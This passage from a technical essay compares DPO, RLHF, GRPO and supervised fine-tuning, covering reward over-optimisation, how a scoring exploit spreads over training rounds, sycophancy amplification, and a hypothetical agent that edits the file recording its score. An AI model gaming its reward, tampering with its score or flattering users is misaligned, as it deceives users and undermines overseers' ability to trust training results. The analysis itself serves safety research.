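Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate but not that particular formula.

We should expect the decline from the way DPO is derived. DPO's loss is the loss for fitting a reward model, written in terms of the policy, so whatever distorts a reward model can distort the policy directly. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. If a feature such as length predicts the winner in the training data, DPO can lower its loss by favouring that feature, even if people don't care about it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia model's implicit reward depended much more on length than those of the larger models.

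DPO can undo the behaviour it is supposed to teach. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes training two chat models only to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training to prefer one refusal to a similar one lowered the probability of both, and some of that probability went to compliant answers. No policy exploited a score, so this may not count as reward hacking, but a developer who watched only the loss would have thought training was going well.

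A weaker version of the claim has some support. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the summarisation task with DPO and with a variant of GRPO. A larger reward model labelled the training data and also judged the results:

| Training | Best win rate during training | Final win rate |
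|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, reward model trained for one pass over the data | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| GRPO, reward model trained for five passes | not reported | 63.3% |

GRPO with the weaker reward model reached a higher peak than DPO but then collapsed, while DPO lost only about three points. One of GRPO's final summaries was a string of fragments separated by slashes. The difference makes sense because GRPO keeps generating new responses and reinforcing whichever ones the reward model overrates, while DPO trains on a fixed set.

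But GRPO with a better-trained reward model finished well ahead of DPO. The five-pass figure comes from a single run with a re-tuned KL penalty, and ten passes gave only 55.3%, so the trend is noisy. Still, in this experiment the quality of the reward model mattered more than whether the method used one.

### "Reinforcement learning is more dangerous than supervised learning"

Some safety researchers would avoid reinforcement learning altogether because they see it as a contest between a learner and a rater. The learner searches for whatever scores well, so it tends to find responses that the rater overrates, and a rater less capable than the learner will miss more of them. In supervised learning, developers choose the examples in advance. The essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* therefore favours safety pretraining, in which developers include many clearly marked examples of good behaviour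 in the pretraining data and then prompt the model for that kind of behaviour.

Supporters of this approach also propose a way to replace reinforcement learning. They would turn the rater into a classifier that labels behaviour as good enough or not, use it to label a large collection of episodes, train a model on those labelled episodes, and prompt the model for "good enough" behaviour. They expect the result to work as well as a model trained by reinforcement learning and to be easier to predict.

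Whether this recipe avoids reinforcement learning depends on where the episodes come from. If the model in training produces them and developers repeat the procedure, the recipe becomes filtered SFT, whose average update is a policy gradient up to a scaling factor that depends on the prompt. Any danger in the policy gradient update is then also present in the supervised version.

We can see what does matter by following an exploit through several rounds. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, 0.01% exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the rest score zero. Repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression then give:

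| Rounds | Exploits, if they score the same as good responses | Exploits, if they score twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.6% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 97.0% |

Both columns apply equally to SFT on scored samples and to reinforcement learning. The exploit spreads only when it can outscore an honest response, and even then it takes many rounds. This supports one part of the case against reinforcement learning, because a pass/fail label gives no extra credit for extreme responses. But reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 has the same advantage.

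A pass/fail label also gives little protection on hard problems. If only one response in a million is a genuine solution and the exploit is as common as before, 99% of the responses that pass after a single round are exploits, so training on them would be a bad idea whichever name the method goes by.

Other researchers reply that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to call dangerous or safe, since even ordinary next-token prediction can be written as reinforcement learning with a suitable reward. They think it matters more how much freedom training leaves. A simulated robot rewarded only for reaching the top of a mountain 15 kilometres away might get there in a way nobody foresaw, such as exploiting a fault in the simulator to launch itself through the air. A robot rewarded for each well-placed step has far fewer options. On this view, imitating a policy that came from reinforcement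 learning is no safer than using the policy itself. The experiments on forgetting are consistent with this, since SFT on data from such a model reproduced its balance of old and new skills.

The freedom may also be the reason for using reinforcement learning. If developers want an AI that invents a new kind of business and runs it for years, nobody can give it examples to copy. Critics of avoiding reinforcement learning say that avoiding it might then mean not building the system at all, which could be good advice but wouldn't make the system safe. Defenders answer that developers could first build assistants for human executives and use the records of their work as training data. The two sides disagree about whether good enough examples can exist, and no result about gradients will resolve that.

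A faulty reward can cause problems when a method trains offline, on a fixed dataset, as well as when it learns online from fresh experience. Some offline methods are more robust because they are pessimistic about actions that the data doesn't cover. DPO trains offline without this pessimism, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it over-optimises.

Only a narrower version of the original claim survives. Training a model for many rounds on its own responses is riskier than one pass over examples that people have checked, when the responses are scored by an imperfect rater that gives some exploits more credit than honest work. Developers can follow the riskier procedure and still call it supervised learning.

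### "Reward only weights updates, so models do not seek it"

Some researchers make a more reassuring claim about reinforcement learning. In a policy gradient method, the reward only sets the strength of each update, and the model doesn't receive it as an input. They conclude that such training gives us no particular reason to expect a model that wants reward, and they object to older arguments that a capable reinforcement learning agent would try to take control of its own reward signal.

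One reply is that those older arguments were about value-based methods, which choose actions by their estimated future reward. That sounds much more like seeking reward. Even actor-critic methods weight their updates by estimates of future reward rather than by the reward just received.

The equivalence between soft Q-learning and policy gradients weakens this reply. With on-policy data, rewards affect a value-based policy much as they affect a policy gradient model, by weighting changes to log-probabilities. If that were enough to show that policy gradient models don't seek reward, it would also show that these value-based models don't.

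But the result also undermines the reassuring claim, because the same updates can be described as training a network to estimate rewards. In the two-action example, where A and B had rewards of 0 and 1, soft Q-learning ends with scores of exactly 0 and 1. A policy gradient method with the same KL penalty may end with different scores, but at its optimum they also differ by 1 once multiplied by β. So the fact that reward "only" weights the updates doesn't prevent a model from learning to predict reward and acting on its predictions.

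Neither description reveals a motive. Suppose an agent can edit the file that records its score, but never had the chance during training. An agent that predicts its score and picks the action with the highest prediction might edit the file as soon as it can. An agent that has only learned habits that earned reward in training might ignore the file. The two could have given every action the same probability throughout training, and so had the same expected reward. To tell them apart, we would have to test them where they can edit the file or examine their internals.

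The value-based reply is stronger for systems that plan. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches through possible continuations before each move. Similar Go programs were known for giving up territory when they were ahead, because they were rewarded for winning by any margin. Critics of the reassuring claim say such a program plainly optimises its reward. Defenders answer that the search relies on a learned evaluation of positions, which may track things that correlated with reward in training.

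The defenders' answer becomes weaker as the search gets longer, because more lines of play reach the end of the game and get their true score. The argument about equivalence must then treat the "trained model" as the network plus the search program, because two identical networks can behave very differently if one uses search and the other plays its most likely move.

### Flaws that equivalent methods share

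An equivalence can transfer bad news as well as reassurance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the reference policy's rate of agreeing. At the KL-regularised optimum, the rate changes by

p (1 − p) (m_agree − m_correct) / Z,

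where m_agree is the average of exp(reward/β) over responses that agree with the user and m_correct is the average over responses that correct the user.

With a weak update, this depends on which group has the higher average reward, but with a strong one, a few very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. One in ten agreeing responses has a reward of 4 and the others have 0, for an average of 0.4, while every correction has a reward of 0.5. Training lowers the rate of agreement very slightly with a weak update (β = 10) but raises it to 62% with a strong one (β = 1).

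The title mentions RLHF, but the formula depends only on the optimum, so it applies equally to a perfectly trained DPO policy and to one round of SFT with exponential weights. If raters prefer agreeable answers, removing the separate reward model won't help. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop the increase.

DPO and RLHF share another flaw, which comes from the KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy contains an exponential, which can turn a modest error in the reward into a large error in the policy. Suppose a reward model overrates a garbled response by 2, β is 0.1, and the reference policy gives that response once in a million attempts. If all other responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy gives the garbled one 99.8% of the time. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes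 adding a chi-squared term, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. With the same error and β, the garbled response would then appear about 18 times in a million.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related fault in both methods. They treat an estimated reward as if it were exact, so if two responses have nearly the same estimated reward, neither method accounts for one estimate resting on far less data. The paper's remedy is to split the comparisons into several parts and train a cautious DPO policy on each. A response's final probability then depends on the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after an adjustment for each policy's overall level, so a response becomes rare if only one policy gives it a high probability. The paper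 proves that this method needs much weaker data coverage than DPO does, but only when the model is a table with a free entry for every response. The method also did better than DPO in tests on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

Fixing a flaw can cause the same problem in both methods. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the length penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

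Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set, because the new problem appears in the responses the retrained policy generates. They extend their analysis to DPO's implicit rewards, but their experiment used only GRPO, so for DPO the problem is a theoretical prediction.

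We should be more careful with analogies that rest on a looser correspondence. Rafailov and colleagues interpret token scores as Q-values and suggest on that basis that DPO inherits a known problem of Q-learning on fixed data. In Q-learning, the value of a state depends on estimates for actions that never appear in the data, and an inflated estimate can spread to other states. A small β makes this worse because it moves the state value from the average of the estimates towards the highest one. In the three-response example, the state value rises from 0.7 for a very large β to 1.84 at β = 0.1. However, these errors spread in Q-learning because it trains one value estimate to match another, and DPO never does this. The analogy is a reason to test DPO for the problem, but it doesn't prove that DPO has it.

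### What a rationale can still do

Rationales are still useful because two methods are equivalent only for given data, β and stopping point, and developers have to choose all of these somehow. A developer who accepts the Bayesian rationale would set β = 1 when the reward is a log-likelihood, whereas one who accepts the insurance rationale would choose a β that matches the expected errors. Two developers who start with the same objective can therefore end up with different models because they believed different things about it.

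For example, a developer who thinks of DPO as a classification problem would naturally decide when to stop training by watching the loss or the accuracy on held-out comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that for a given model size, neither was closely related to the quality of the model's summaries. A developer who thinks of DPO as optimising a policy against an uncertain reward would sample from the model during training and compare the outputs. With a weak KL penalty, that developer might stop after a quarter of the data and have a better model than if they had trained on all of it.

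A good rationale also lets researchers predict where an equivalence will fail. Swamy and colleagues used the idea of a generation-verification gap to predict, correctly, that online DPO would lose most of its advantage on two-word summaries. They could not have predicted this from the theorem that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, because that theorem gives no reason to expect an advantage at all.

Finally, a method may produce something useful besides the policy, such as the reward model that Leike and colleagues wanted people to inspect. Ono and colleagues use the reward model to calculate, for each response, how much its last layer would have to change to reverse the judgement that the response is above or below average. Their method gives less weight to responses whose judgement is easily reversed. With the same weak reward model that had left GRPO at 21.0%, their method ended at 60.0%.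 Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses, a method from earlier work, raised GRPO to 57.6%.

However, a reward model doesn't always help. In the same experiments, a method that penalised disagreement between three reward models ended at 6.1%. DPO users can inspect the implicit reward instead, though it is sensitive to wording.

Each of these benefits comes from a practical difference that the rationale leads to, such as a different β, an earlier stop or an extra model to examine. If the rationale leads to no such difference, the original argument applies and the rationale adds no safety.

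### A test for safety claims

When someone says that one method is safer than another, we can ask which quantity differs between the methods and whether the safety claim depends on it.

The answer to the first question is often missing from the method's name. It could be who wrote the training responses, who or what scored them, the strength or form of the KL penalty, the number of rounds, the size of a network, or the point at which training stopped. The code is also worth checking, since two programs described as using a KL penalty may train towards different policies. To answer the second question, we need to measure the behaviour in the claim. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring it on responses from the newly trained policy and tracking several traits together, such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

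Suppose a company says that its chatbot flatters users less because it switched from RLHF to DPO. At the shared optimum, the amount of flattery depends on the comparisons, the reference policy and β. If the company kept all three the same, it needs to explain the improvement, and a plausible explanation is that at least one of its models was far from the optimum. If it also replaced raters who had rewarded agreement, the new comparisons are the more likely cause. Running RLHF on those comparisons would test this directly, because it should also remove most of the flattery if they are the cause.
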